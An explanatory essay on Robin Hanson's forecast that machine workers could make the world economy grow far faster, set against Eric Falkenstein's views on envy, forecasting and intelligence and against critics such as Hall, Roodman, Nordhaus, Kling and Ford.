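# Eric Falkenstein and Robin Hanson on the Singularity and future growth

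## Falkenstein, Hanson and what is on record between them

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who argues that the world economy may someday grow far faster than it does now, most likely because machines take over human work. He calls such a jump a singularity. Eric Falkenstein is a finance economist whose main claim is that risky investments do not generally earn higher returns. Both men blogged about economics in the late 2000s, and each wrote approvingly of the other's work on social status. No signed post or comment has come to light in which Falkenstein disputes Hanson on the Singularity, machine workers or AI, though one may exist among the posts and threads of 2008 to 2011. The known record consists of a friendly exchange about status and investment, along with Falkenstein's opinions on growth, forecasting and intelligence, which relate only indirectly to Hanson's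 claims.

### Two economists and their blogs

Hanson has published in journals ranging from *Science* to *Medical Hypotheses*. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists two books. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an imagined economy staffed by emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives. His blog, Overcoming Bias, began as a group blog. Babcock, PeerInfinity and Nesov write in *Overcoming Bias* that most of the early posts were by Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. After LessWrong was founded in 2009, Yudkowsky and other contributors moved there, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

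Falkenstein spent most of his career in banks and hedge funds. According to the *About Me* page on Falkenblog, his blog, he earned a doctorate in economics at Northwestern University in 1994 with a dissertation on the low returns of highly volatile shares. He then set up a system for measuring trading risk at the bank KeyCorp, developed a model for the rating agency Moody's that predicts defaults by private companies, and managed portfolios at several funds. He has published two books, *Finding Alpha* and *The Missing Risk Premium*. Kirkus Reviews dates the second to August 2012 and gives the same outline of his career.

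In 2007 Falkenstein was posting on the site Mahalanobis. He started his own blog, Falkenblog, in 2008, according to the note introducing the reprint of Falkenstein (2015) in *History of Low Volatility Investing*. He published a post titled "Bye" in September 2013 but later returned to post occasionally. He says he blogged to champion his "pet ideas", usually low-volatility investing or libertarian politics. That list does not include the future of machine intelligence, which may partly explain why he wrote so little about it.

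### A jump in growth is not a runaway machine

People use the word "singularity" for at least two forecasts, and it is easy to reject one of them while accepting the other.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson defines a singularity as an "overwhelming departure" from past trends. He expects an economic one more dramatic than the changes that farming and industry brought, and thinks human-level machine intelligence could set it off. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he estimates that growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold if the next jump resembled the last two. His forecast doesn't require any single machine to be a genius or any single company to own the machines.

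"Foom" is the nickname for a different idea, in which one AI system improves its own design, each improvement helps it find the next, and it soon surpasses the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints Hanson's description of the scenario. An AI and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and use it to race ahead. Hanson calls this a "local" explosion and doubts it will happen. Muehlhauser counts him among the idea's most informed critics.

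Hanson debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects both rounds. Both men accepted that machine intelligence could transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one small project could do it alone. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come in many small pieces from many firms, which would trade with one another and copy one another's advances, so that the whole economy sped up.

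A person who finds it absurd that one brilliant program could outthink everyone else is therefore on Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Rejecting his growth forecast requires a separate argument, such as that machines will not replace enough human labour or that politics will hold growth down. Falkenstein wrote something close to the second argument.

### Status, envy and the end of growth

Falkenstein's central idea starts from the textbook assumption that each extra dollar makes a person better off, but by less than the dollar before. Someone with those preferences dislikes gambles and will hold a risky asset only if it pays more on average, a difference economists call a risk premium. Falkenstein holds that this premium is absent from most kinds of asset. In "Why Envy Dominates Greed", a Falkenblog post of 28 March 2010, he explains that this is because people care mainly about how their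 wealth compares with other people's.

His example has two assets with the same average payoff. The payoffs differ between good and bad times by 30 points for one and 10 for the other. If the average is 100, to take an illustrative figure, the first asset pays 115 in good times and 85 in bad, and the second pays 105 and 95, so the first looks three times as risky. An investor who holds half of each gets 110 or 90. Compared with this mix, the first asset is 5 points ahead in good times and 5 behind in bad times, and the second is the reverse. The two assets are therefore equally risky for someone who cares only about relative position, so neither has to offer a premium.

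Falkenstein had been making the argument since at least May 2007, when Econlib (2007) picked up his suggestion that a concern for relative status might also explain persistent irrationality about public policy. When Falkenstein published a book on the subject in 2009, Hanson wrote, "My best guess is that Eric is basically right" (Econlib, 2009). This is Hanson's only direct response to Falkenstein on record. Hanson went further, guessing that the very riskiest investments earn *less* than safer ones because enough investors will accept a lower average return for a chance to finish richest of all. He was not optimistic that Falkenstein would get much credit for the idea, even if it proved clearly right.

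In the 2010 post, Falkenstein in turn cites Hanson's view that art, charity and humour are often ways of signalling something about oneself. He also cites Hanson's suggestion that birth rates have fallen in rich countries partly because success at work gives women more status than full-time motherhood. Falkenstein considers this an example of envy, since the aim is to outdo one's peers.

Turning to growth, he writes that after two centuries of industrial progress it is easy to assume that income per head will rise by 2% a year forever, and to forget the great civilisations that fell. He guesses, with a "perhaps", that they fell because envious majorities pulled down the small, talented minority that creates most of the art, science and technology on which later generations build. In his account, this happens through redistribution in mild cases and massacre in extreme ones, and once the minority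 is gone, nobody makes further advances. For the extreme cases he relies on Amy Chua's *World on Fire*, citing its point that genocides tend to target elites. For the slower version he draws on Helmut Schoeck's *Envy*, which describes cultures where people see any neighbour's success as a loss to themselves and so fail to adopt better ways of farming. His counterexample is Japan, which showed what he considers rare humility by admitting it was behind, copied western technology and modernised quickly.

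This is the closest Falkenstein's known writing comes to Hanson's subject, but it is about whether growth could stop, while Hanson asks whether it could leap upward. The two views are compatible, because a society could tear down its most productive members before or after the machines arrive, or never do so. Falkenstein's evidence is thin for a claim about the whole world. He mentions the builders of the pyramids, Cuzco and the Pantheon, but does not show that envy brought any of them down, and Cuzco, the Inca capital, fell to Spanish invaders. These were separate civilisations, and the collapse of one did not end growth everywhere. Envy might matter more in a single world economy where talent has nowhere else to go, though Falkenstein does not make that argument.

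The same post contains a more unsettling point for anyone who looks forward to fast growth. Japanese incomes rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, Falkenstein notes, and the Japanese remained about as happy as before. Economists call such findings Easterlin's paradox. If people mostly want to outrank each other, there is no paradox, because growth cannot raise everyone's rank, and total output becomes a misleading thing to maximise. That would make Hanson's future less worth wanting without making it any less likely. (The text of the post is not purely a document of 2010. It refers readers to *The Missing Risk Premium*, which came out in 2012, so Falkenstein must have revised it.)

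Hanson appears again, as an ally, in "Economath and the Drake Equation" (Falkenblog, 25 August 2013). Economists had been arguing online about whether their field relies too heavily on mathematics. Falkenstein lists Hanson among those who thought it did and attacks the opposing position, held by Paul Krugman. He uses the example of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy humans might be able to contact. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, and several other terms. Most of these can only be guessed, so the answer can fall anywhere between zero and a hundred billion. Falkenstein concludes that "an expression that can imply anything implies nothing". He also criticises a standard model of how much money people hold, which follows neatly from a few assumptions and a little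 calculus but does not fit the data. He does not want economists to give up rigour altogether, however, because he thinks sociologists do no better without it.

Falkenstein applies the Drake objection to economists' equations in general. A critic could apply it to forecasts about emulations, which also depend on a chain of uncertain steps. But Hanson's growth forecast is less flexible than the Drake equation, because it gives a definite range, a 60- to 250-fold speed-up, which could turn out wrong.

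Readers challenged Hanson on his blog, Overcoming Bias. One commenter objected that his historical data showed growth flattening between 500 and 300 BC, a period the commenter thought should show a steep rise. Someone replying called the commenter "Phil", so the objection was evidently not Falkenstein's. Stored copies of the thread omit commenters' signatures, and nothing ties any of the other comments to Falkenstein.

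### Models, forecasts and very clever people

More of Falkenstein's opinions survive on Isegoria, a blog that often quoted him in 2009 and 2010. The passages below don't address Hanson, but they discuss how far to trust economic models and how much high intelligence is worth, which both matter when forecasting growth from thinking machines.

The March 2010 passage on models appears in Isegoria's *Gary Gorton vs. Michael Lewis* (2010). Edmund Phelps, a Nobel laureate, had said in an interview that macroeconomics had made great progress over the previous generation. Falkenstein disagreed. Some of what Phelps counted as progress was discovering that earlier theories were wrong, such as the Phillips curve, a supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Falkenstein saw little achievement in becoming enthusiastic about a bad idea and then refuting it. He wrote that the newer mathematical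 techniques only let economists show more rigorously "that some things could be true". As evidence he pointed to the multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. By his account Robert Barro put it at minus 1.1 and Joseph Stiglitz at around 2, so two respected economists disagreed on whether spending helps or hurts. They also had no agreed explanation of why poor countries are poor.

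If that is right, a formal model of wages in an economy of machine workers shows what could happen but not whether it will. The complaint has less force against the part of Hanson's case that extends a historical pattern, because that part depends on whether the pattern is real rather than on a theory of the whole economy.

Falkenstein also wrote about extrapolation, arguing in an August 2009 post reproduced by Isegoria (2009) that good forecasts strike most people as too simple. He described an experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards in which people guessed the colour of the next card in a random sequence that was 70% blue and 30% red. The subjects guessed blue about 70% of the time, so their guesses looked like the sequence. That strategy is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing blue is right 70% of the time. Falkenstein thought forecasters make the same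 mistake when they add realistic detail, since each detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. He reported that models with four variables predict the economy better than models with 400 equations.

This advice counts against any richly detailed picture of life among the ems, although Hanson's central claim about growth could hold even if most of the details were wrong. It favors his growth forecast in one respect, because the forecast is very simple. But someone who strictly followed the card experiment would bet on the usual outcome every time, and in any given year the usual outcome is that growth stays roughly where it was. That bet would be right in most years but would give no warning of a rare break.

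In November 2009, Falkenstein expressed doubts about the value of very high intelligence. He said that the very smart people he had met held more unconventional ideas than others did, and that most of those ideas were "crazy". His explanation was that students are rewarded for answering other people's questions quickly and accurately, but after school they have to choose their own questions, and the cleverest are drawn to unusual ones that usually lead nowhere. He concluded that the best IQ is nearer 125 than 180, and guessed that 125 was also the most common score among presidents and chief executives.

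The evidence is personal, drawn from acquaintances, people with doctorates and meetings of the high-IQ society Mensa. The guess about leaders is also weaker support than it looks. Three months earlier, in another post on Isegoria, Falkenstein had argued that people do not want highly intelligent rulers because such rulers would be harder to control. If so, leaders might cluster around 125 because people choose such leaders, whether or not they do the job best.

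Innovation can also be good for an economy when it is bad for the inventor. Falkenstein wrote that innovation tends to be counterproductive "for the innovator". For every Einstein or Steve Jobs, many others lived and died in obscurity. But everyone else benefits from what Einstein found and loses little from the failures. An economy could grow quickly on a large number of mostly wrong ideas, provided that people can test them cheaply and discard the bad ones. Hanson's scenario also does not need minds with an IQ of 180. Emulations of a capable worker with an IQ of 125 would be enough, and employers could run as many copies as they wanted.

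In October 2009 Falkenstein applied the same scepticism to government. The Obama administration had announced $3.4 billion in grants for advanced electricity-grid projects, and he objected to the belief behind them that clever officials can pick the right technologies. He wrote that extreme intelligence and mastery of detail do not "scale at the managerial level". The head of a large organisation cannot direct everything and should not try, he argued, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. He thought people who are smart but not too smart have an advantage, because they realise they do not know more than everyone else. He credited the economist Friedrich Hayek with the underlying point that markets work although nobody designed them.

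This would be a serious objection to foom, which requires a single system to outperform a world of specialists. It fits well with Hanson's expectation that progress will be spread across many competing firms. One could answer that Falkenstein was describing human managers, who run short of time and attention long before IQ limits them, and that a machine might not have the same limits. His argument does not cover that possibility.

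In the same post, Falkenstein made a point about batteries that is harder for Hanson to reconcile with his view. He complained that politicians talk as if batteries with ten times the power would appear if somebody tried. Electric cars are older than the petrol engine, phones and laptops constantly run flat, and whoever builds a much better battery stands to make a fortune. Companies had been trying for years. When investors still hold back, he suggested, the most likely reason is that the expected return is low. A large reward does not guarantee an invention, whether it is a better battery or a machine that can do human work. This argument is only about when such machines might arrive, though, and not about how fast the economy would grow once they existed.

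## Hanson's argument that growth could speed up again

Hanson set out his growth forecast for general readers in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, drawing on a technical paper he had first written ten years earlier. The argument has four steps:

1. The economy has spent nearly all of its past in a few long "growth modes", each with a roughly steady growth rate.
2. Each switch to a new mode multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250.
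3. Another switch is therefore plausible, and the earlier ones are among the few guides to how large it would be.
4. The likeliest cause is machine intelligence at about the human level.

The published article sounds more certain than Hanson was. He wrote on his blog that its opening put things "a bit too boldly". In his last draft, he wrote that the economy "may" go through a change "just as dramatic" as the earlier two, but the printed version has him expecting a bigger one.

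### Three modes and two jumps

Hanson describes each mode by its doubling time, which is how long the economy takes to double at a steady growth rate. Over roughly 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the number of humans and their ancestors rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. He uses population as a stand-in for output in this period, since most people lived near subsistence. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as during the farming era.

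Hanson expects growth within a mode to be steady because the world economy has so many parts that improving any one of them barely changes the total. Personal computers doubled in power for the same price every couple of years, yet people typing documents noticed little difference from one machine to the next. On this view, writing and computers were ordinary events within a mode, and only whatever lay behind farming and industry changed the growth rate.

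The same reasoning rules out most candidates for the next jump. Energy, transport and mining each make up a small share of a rich economy, so even a large advance in one of them would add little to overall growth. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson looks to machines that can do human work. He gives three reasons why they would speed up growth. First, manufacturers could build a machine worker much faster than families and schools can raise a human one, and he thinks this alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would fall at that pace too. Third, a faster-growing economy would put more money into improving computers.

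In 2008 Hanson thought that copying human brains was the best chance of getting such machines within a century. By March 2023, in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk, Again*, he acknowledged that they might come "in more alien forms".

### A week, a month or three months

Hanson writes in the article that if the next jump resembles the last two, the economy will soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". The numbers he gives instead imply a doubling time between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60). He does not explain the difference.

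Hanson's earlier work suggests where the published range came from. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output. In his preferred version, the switch from farming to industry is still under way, and the industrial doubling time is heading towards 6.3 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hal Finney (2004) reposted an essay in which Hanson also gives a "real industry doubling time of about six years". Dividing six years by 60 and by 250 gives about five weeks and nine days, close to the published range. If that is what Hanson did, he mixed two estimates of the industrial doubling time, because the 60-fold jump from farming to industry assumes 15 years. With six years, the jump was about 150-fold.

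Hanson's forecasts have varied a good deal over the years. The first known one is in an email announcing his 1998 paper *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

| Year | Next doubling time | When the new mode might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |
| 2008 | a week to a month | overdue, or around 2075 |
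| 2023 | "every few months or faster" | in the next few centuries |

The 2023 wording fits the simple sum better than the 2008 wording does. The predicted date has also moved later, from within 50 years to some time in the next few centuries.

An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. When a reader asked what such growth would mean, the economist Arnold Kling (2008) answered that people would produce twice as much real stuff each month. He agreed that this was ridiculously fast by today's standards, but pointed out that the growth of the past 50 years would have looked ridiculous in 1500.

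### Two jumps are not many

The ends of the 60 to 250 range are the values observed in only two events, so a third could fall outside it. Hanson sometimes adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with the largest brains doubling in size about every 34 million years, but he concedes that brain size is not obviously comparable to economic output.

We can test the method on the jump from farming to industry. Someone in 1700 who knew only about the earlier 250-fold jump to farming would have divided farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 and predicted a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The actual figure has been about 15 years. The forecaster would have been right that a huge acceleration was possible, but would have overestimated the new growth rate by a factor of about four.

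Hanson ran a different check, fitting his curves to the data up to 1900 and projecting output over the next century. One model projected that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model projected only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of full industrial growth around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. The result is respectable, but industry was already well established by 1900, so the check shows that the curves can project a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

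The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's preferred model, in which old and new growth modes can help or displace each other, forecasts a doubling time of about two weeks. A simpler model that adds four growing sectors together fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

Falkenstein's complaint that macroeconomic models show only what could be true applies here, although he did not direct it at Hanson. Two models that fit the past about equally well give next doubling times that differ by a factor of up to about 150. Someone who shared Falkenstein's distrust would ignore the figure of two weeks, but would still have to explain why growth sped up so much twice before, since those jumps don't depend on either model.

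### Very old data

Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated ancient output from ancient population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's numbers, which were based on speculations from 1960, with two newer population estimates. His series therefore relies on a couple of data points for nearly the whole hunting era.

In the Overcoming Bias thread about the article, one commenter distrusted all premodern population figures. The commenter wrote that nobody knew even Afghanistan's current population to within a factor of two, and that estimates for Native Americans varied about 30-fold. In an unsigned reply to the objection about flat growth in classical times, someone, evidently Hanson, wrote that historians disagree about the population of that period.

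Errors in the starting head count have a modest effect on the result. If there were 2,500 people at the start rather than 10,000, the hunting era contained about two more doublings, and the jump to farming shrinks from about 250-fold to 210-fold. The assumption of steady growth is a bigger weakness. Two endpoints give only an average rate, so a long standstill followed by a burst would produce the same doubling time. Hanson cites genetic evidence that "cannot reject" steady growth, but this falls well short of confirming it.

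Hanson admits in the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* that the early data are "pretty poor", and proposes a test. Many archaeologists used to believe that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be an extra revolution that doesn't fit his model. He points to newer finds that make the change look gradual, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features typical of much later villages. These finds help his case, but they concern tools and houses and are weak evidence about growth rates. A reader objected that the forecast was barely testable, since a jump "within a century or so" might come after everyone who had read it was dead.

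### Other ways to continue the series

J. Storrs Hall accepts Hanson's two jumps but expects a much smaller third one. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he objects that if every jump multiplies growth by a similar amount, the growth modes keep getting shorter and output becomes infinite at a definite date. He avoids this by letting the multiplier shrink. It fell from 250 to 60, roughly a quarter of its earlier value, so the next would be 15, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one.

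Hall also has a reason for expecting the economy to double about once a year. He thinks a new way of handling information precedes each jump in growth and grows at the speed the economy later reaches. Scientific papers doubled every 15 years from the 1700s, long before the economy grew that fast. Computers and the internet have doubled about once a year, so he expects annual economic growth of 70% to 100%, probably starting between the 2020s and the 2040s.

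Hall calls this estimate a shot in the dark, which is fair, since he gets the rule for shrinking multipliers from a single comparison. The estimate also depends on the 15-year figure. With Hanson's six years, the multipliers are about 250 and 150, the next would be about 90, and the doubling time would be three or four weeks. Hall's argument about information is more interesting, and Hanson had noticed the same match between journals and industry. There is no recorded reply from Hanson to Hall, but in his paper Hanson had already agreed that an endless series of jumps was unreasonable, and he expected growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next one. A doubling time of one year also falls within the range of Hanson's simpler model.

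A more basic challenge is that there may be no separate modes. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats history as one long acceleration. A bigger economy has more people and ideas, so it grows faster. By his estimate, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. His median date for infinite output is 2047. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations".

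Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. His caution is justified, because a similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population did not grow as the curve predicted.

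Hanson's paper partly answers this kind of model. The best smooth curve he could find had an average error of 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors his models, because they have eight adjustable numbers and the smooth curve has three. Recent history is better evidence for his view. Income per head in the United States has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman admits that his own theory has trouble explaining growth this constant. Hanson expects steady growth in the middle of a mode. Roodman objects that Hanson's equations treat industry as already present among our ape-like ancestors, growing but too small to notice. Hanson also suggests, more plausibly, that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, but his equations do not include this.

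### Looking for the next jump

Economists have also looked for signs that a jump is coming. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He argues that cheap computing can cause one only if firms can easily use it in place of labour and other inputs. In that case, computing takes over more and more of production and growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the inputs that computing cannot replace limit how fast the economy grows.

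He ran six tests on American data. Productivity growth was not accelerating, having peaked in the 1950s. Capital was not rising relative to output, and he found no sign that bad measurement was hiding a boom. Evidence on how easily capital replaces labour was ambiguous. The other two tests were weakly positive: capital was taking a growing share of income, and information technology and software were a growing share of capital. But when he extended those trends, the singularity was still about a century or more away.

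These results are evidence against a singularity that builds up slowly, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's. In his 2004 essay, Hanson imagined growth of 6% in 2040, a rise too small to notice in 2041, then 8%, 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in successive years. In that scenario, Nordhaus's tests might well have come out negative in 2040. Hanson's forecast is harder to refute because he expects almost no warning, whereas Nordhaus expects plenty, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true.

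Growth figures up to 2026 look like the old mode. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is growth of about 3.7% a year, a little slower than Hanson's 15-year doubling. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, output per worker would still take 26 years to double. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows up Nordhaus's question, reported "no decisive evidence of transformation" in July 2026. Forecasters surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a median of 2.5% for annual US growth, and around 4% if AI advances rapidly. Even at 4%, output would take almost 18 years to double.

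AI capabilities are improving at something closer to the speeds Hanson describes. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours at that success rate, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

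Hanson writes that many things grow much faster than the economy, but nearly all of them slow down when they reach limits set by the size of the economy around them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that the overall growth rate rises to match its own. Computing has not done this so far. The economist Charles Jones, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that a desktop machine has 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed at around 2%.

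In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) blames "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and that slow step holds up the rest. He thinks growth will accelerate only after machines do the vast majority of such steps. Hanson sets a similar condition, that machines can do most important mental tasks as well as people can. They differ mainly over how much the remaining human tasks would hold back the economy.

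Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. Hanson similarly concluded in a 1998 essay that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to bring very fast growth quickly. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile it with the 1998 one.

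Hanson's summary of the 1998 essay, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, leaves room for an exception if a technology improves almost every kind of investment. A machine that could do nearly any job might qualify. He also expects fast machine minds to take over key positions of authority and displace slow human committees, which would remove much of the delay that Kapoor and his co-authors describe. But the committees would first have to give the machines that authority, and they would make that decision as slowly as they make others now.

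## Hanson's economy of machine workers

In 1998, ten years before his magazine article, Hanson worked out what machine workers would do to wages and output. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he takes a textbook model of growth and adds machines that can do a person's job.

While machines do only a few jobs, they complement human labour. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a firm with better computers in its accounts department gets more out of its sales staff, and wages rise. Once a machine can do the selling for less than a salesperson earns, it becomes a substitute for human labour. Firms can then add machine workers as fast as they can build them. Output grows much faster, and wages fall towards the cost of a machine.

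### The production function

The simplest version of the model rests on one equation:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is output per year.
- A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour, the sum of human workers (H) and machines that can replace them (U).
- K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education.
- M is ordinary computers, which help workers but cannot replace them.
- α, β and γ measure how much each input matters. If α is .25, then 1% more labour raises output by about a quarter of 1%.

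Hanson sets α at .25, β at .5 and γ at .02. These add up to less than 1, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose this to keep his estimates conservative.

A machine worker has to earn enough to cover the interest on its price, plus the value it loses each year as newer computers get cheaper. While human wages are below that sum, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise in line with output per person. Once wages reach it, investors build machine workers until people and machines earn the same. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

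Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Before machine workers, growth is

(1% + .25 × 1.5% + .02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − .5 − .02) = 4.3% a year,

so output doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace people, labour's .25 joins the computers' .02, and growth becomes

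(1% + .27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − .5 − .27) = 45% a year,

which doubles output every 18 months. The top line rises because labour now gets cheaper at the speed of computers instead of growing at the speed of families. The bottom line shrinks because the economy can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output.

On these figures, wages halve every two years, while the number of machine workers doubles in about ten months. Someone who owns a constant share of the world's capital does very well, because the income from it grows with the economy. Suppose a person starts with $20,000 in wages and $20,000 in investment income. Two years later, the wages have fallen to $10,000 and the investment income has risen to about $49,000. A person with only the wages has half the income they started with.

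Hanson also tries a version of the model with many kinds of job, in which machines start with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. The change can still be quick. In one of his examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

Wages fall only if machines take over nearly all work. Some customers may pay extra to be served by a real person, for instance because it carries status. If such work keeps α at .05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with output again.

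### From .25 to .241

In a variation on the model, technology improves through experience, so faster production also brings faster progress. Growth is then

α × population growth ÷ (1 − β − φ − γ ÷ (1 − ψ)),

where φ measures how much general technology gains from past production, and ψ how much computer prices fall as more computers are made. Hanson picks φ = .23 and ψ = .89 to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. He then lowers α from .25 to .241 and moves the difference to γ, as if machines had taken over less than 4% of what people do. The doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months.

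This happens because the denominator was already close to zero. It falls from about .09 to about .006, and dividing by so small a number gives a huge result. At α = .24 steady growth disappears and the economy accelerates without limit. Rounding also affects the result, so anyone who reworks the example with φ and ψ as printed, to two decimal places, gets nearly 15 months instead of 13.

No economist can measure labour's contribution to the third decimal place, so the 13-month figure is useless as a forecast. The variation also fits poorly with what has happened since, because firms have very probably automated more than 4% of the work people did in 1998 and growth has not accelerated sharply. New kinds of work may have made up for the old, but Hanson leaves new jobs out of the paper. He presents the example as a demonstration and returns to his main model, where the same change only cuts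 the doubling time to 14 years, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

The main model's speed-up is also only about tenfold, compared with the 60-fold to 250-fold jump that Hanson takes from history. To get a jump that large, he needs the stronger assumption that factories can make workers as well as machinery, which he explains in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, he writes, but extra machinery is of little use without people to work it. If factories could make the workers too, output would grow in proportion to capital, and the economy might double every month or so.

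### Copying a brain without understanding it

The equations work for any machine that can replace a worker. Hanson expected emulations first because engineers could build one without knowing how thinking works. He recounts making this argument to the economist and podcast host Russ Roberts in Overcoming Bias' *Roberts On Robots* (2011). A brain is a large number of cells that send signals to one another, and scientists know fairly well how the parts interact locally. A good enough model of the parts and their connections must therefore behave as the whole brain does, even if nobody can explain why.

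He expected the alternative, programming intelligence directly, to be slow. A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias post *Ford's Rise of Robots* gave his best guess for human-level AI as two to four centuries.

Roberts doubted that the brain is only its physical parts, and said that as a religious person he could imagine something unobservable. Economics cannot settle what minds are, but a copy only has to do the job to affect wages. A weaker doubt is more troublesome for Hanson, which is that a "good enough" copy could require far more biological detail than anyone can scan.

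Roberts also doubted that wages would fall. Hanson asked him to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour, and argued that letting them all in would push wages down to a dollar. Roberts answered that the newcomers would make some other labour more valuable. Hanson's own paper supports Roberts if some work remains that only people can do and that work keeps its share of income. If no such work remains, it supports Hanson.

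Arnold Kling had criticized the technology itself on Econlib in October 2009. He argued that most human intelligence is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through the senses and find hard to put into words, while AI tries to achieve the same intelligence through top-down design. He expected computers to be "economically significant but not paradigm-shifting". Hanson replied in the comments that an emulation would inherit all of a person's tacit knowledge.

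Three days later Kling complained on Econlib that the claim that someone will someday reverse-engineer the brain can never be proved wrong, since even a thousand years of failure would not refute it. He asked engineers to name milestones and offered to bet against them, but nobody in the thread took the bet. Hanson asked whether there was any subject on which Kling deferred to people who had studied it more. Kling said he deferred in many situations, but not to AI experts, because he had less confidence in their knowledge than they did. One reader pointed him to the *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, a technical study of what emulating a brain would require.

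Kling had the stronger argument about milestones, because Hanson's question about deference did not supply any. He was half right about tacit knowledge. The AI systems that now do office and research work learned their skills from very large amounts of data, not from hand-written rules or scanned brains. Another commenter on Kling's first post had suggested roughly this, noting that computers could learn from experience and pass the results on perfectly to the next generation.

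Hanson's model still applies if the machine workers are not emulations of human brains, because U can stand for any machine worker. But much of *The Age of Em* depends on emulation, since Hanson derives the ems' habits, politics and loyalties from their being copies of people.

### Who would buy the output?

Martin Ford, who ran a software company and wrote *The Lights in the Tunnel*, accepted that machines would take most jobs but thought this would cause a slump. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), he argued that workers are also customers, so if wages collapse, spending will too, and firms that expect no customers will not invest. He thought the owners in Hanson's scenario would not be rich either, because shares are worth only what companies can earn by selling things. He called it circular to expect rising share prices to pay for the missing consumption.

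Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that firms could make what the rich want, and that an economy can grow as well by making elite products as mass ones. If labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, whatever happens to stock prices. He added that extreme inequality might be wrong or politically dangerous, but would not shrink the economy.

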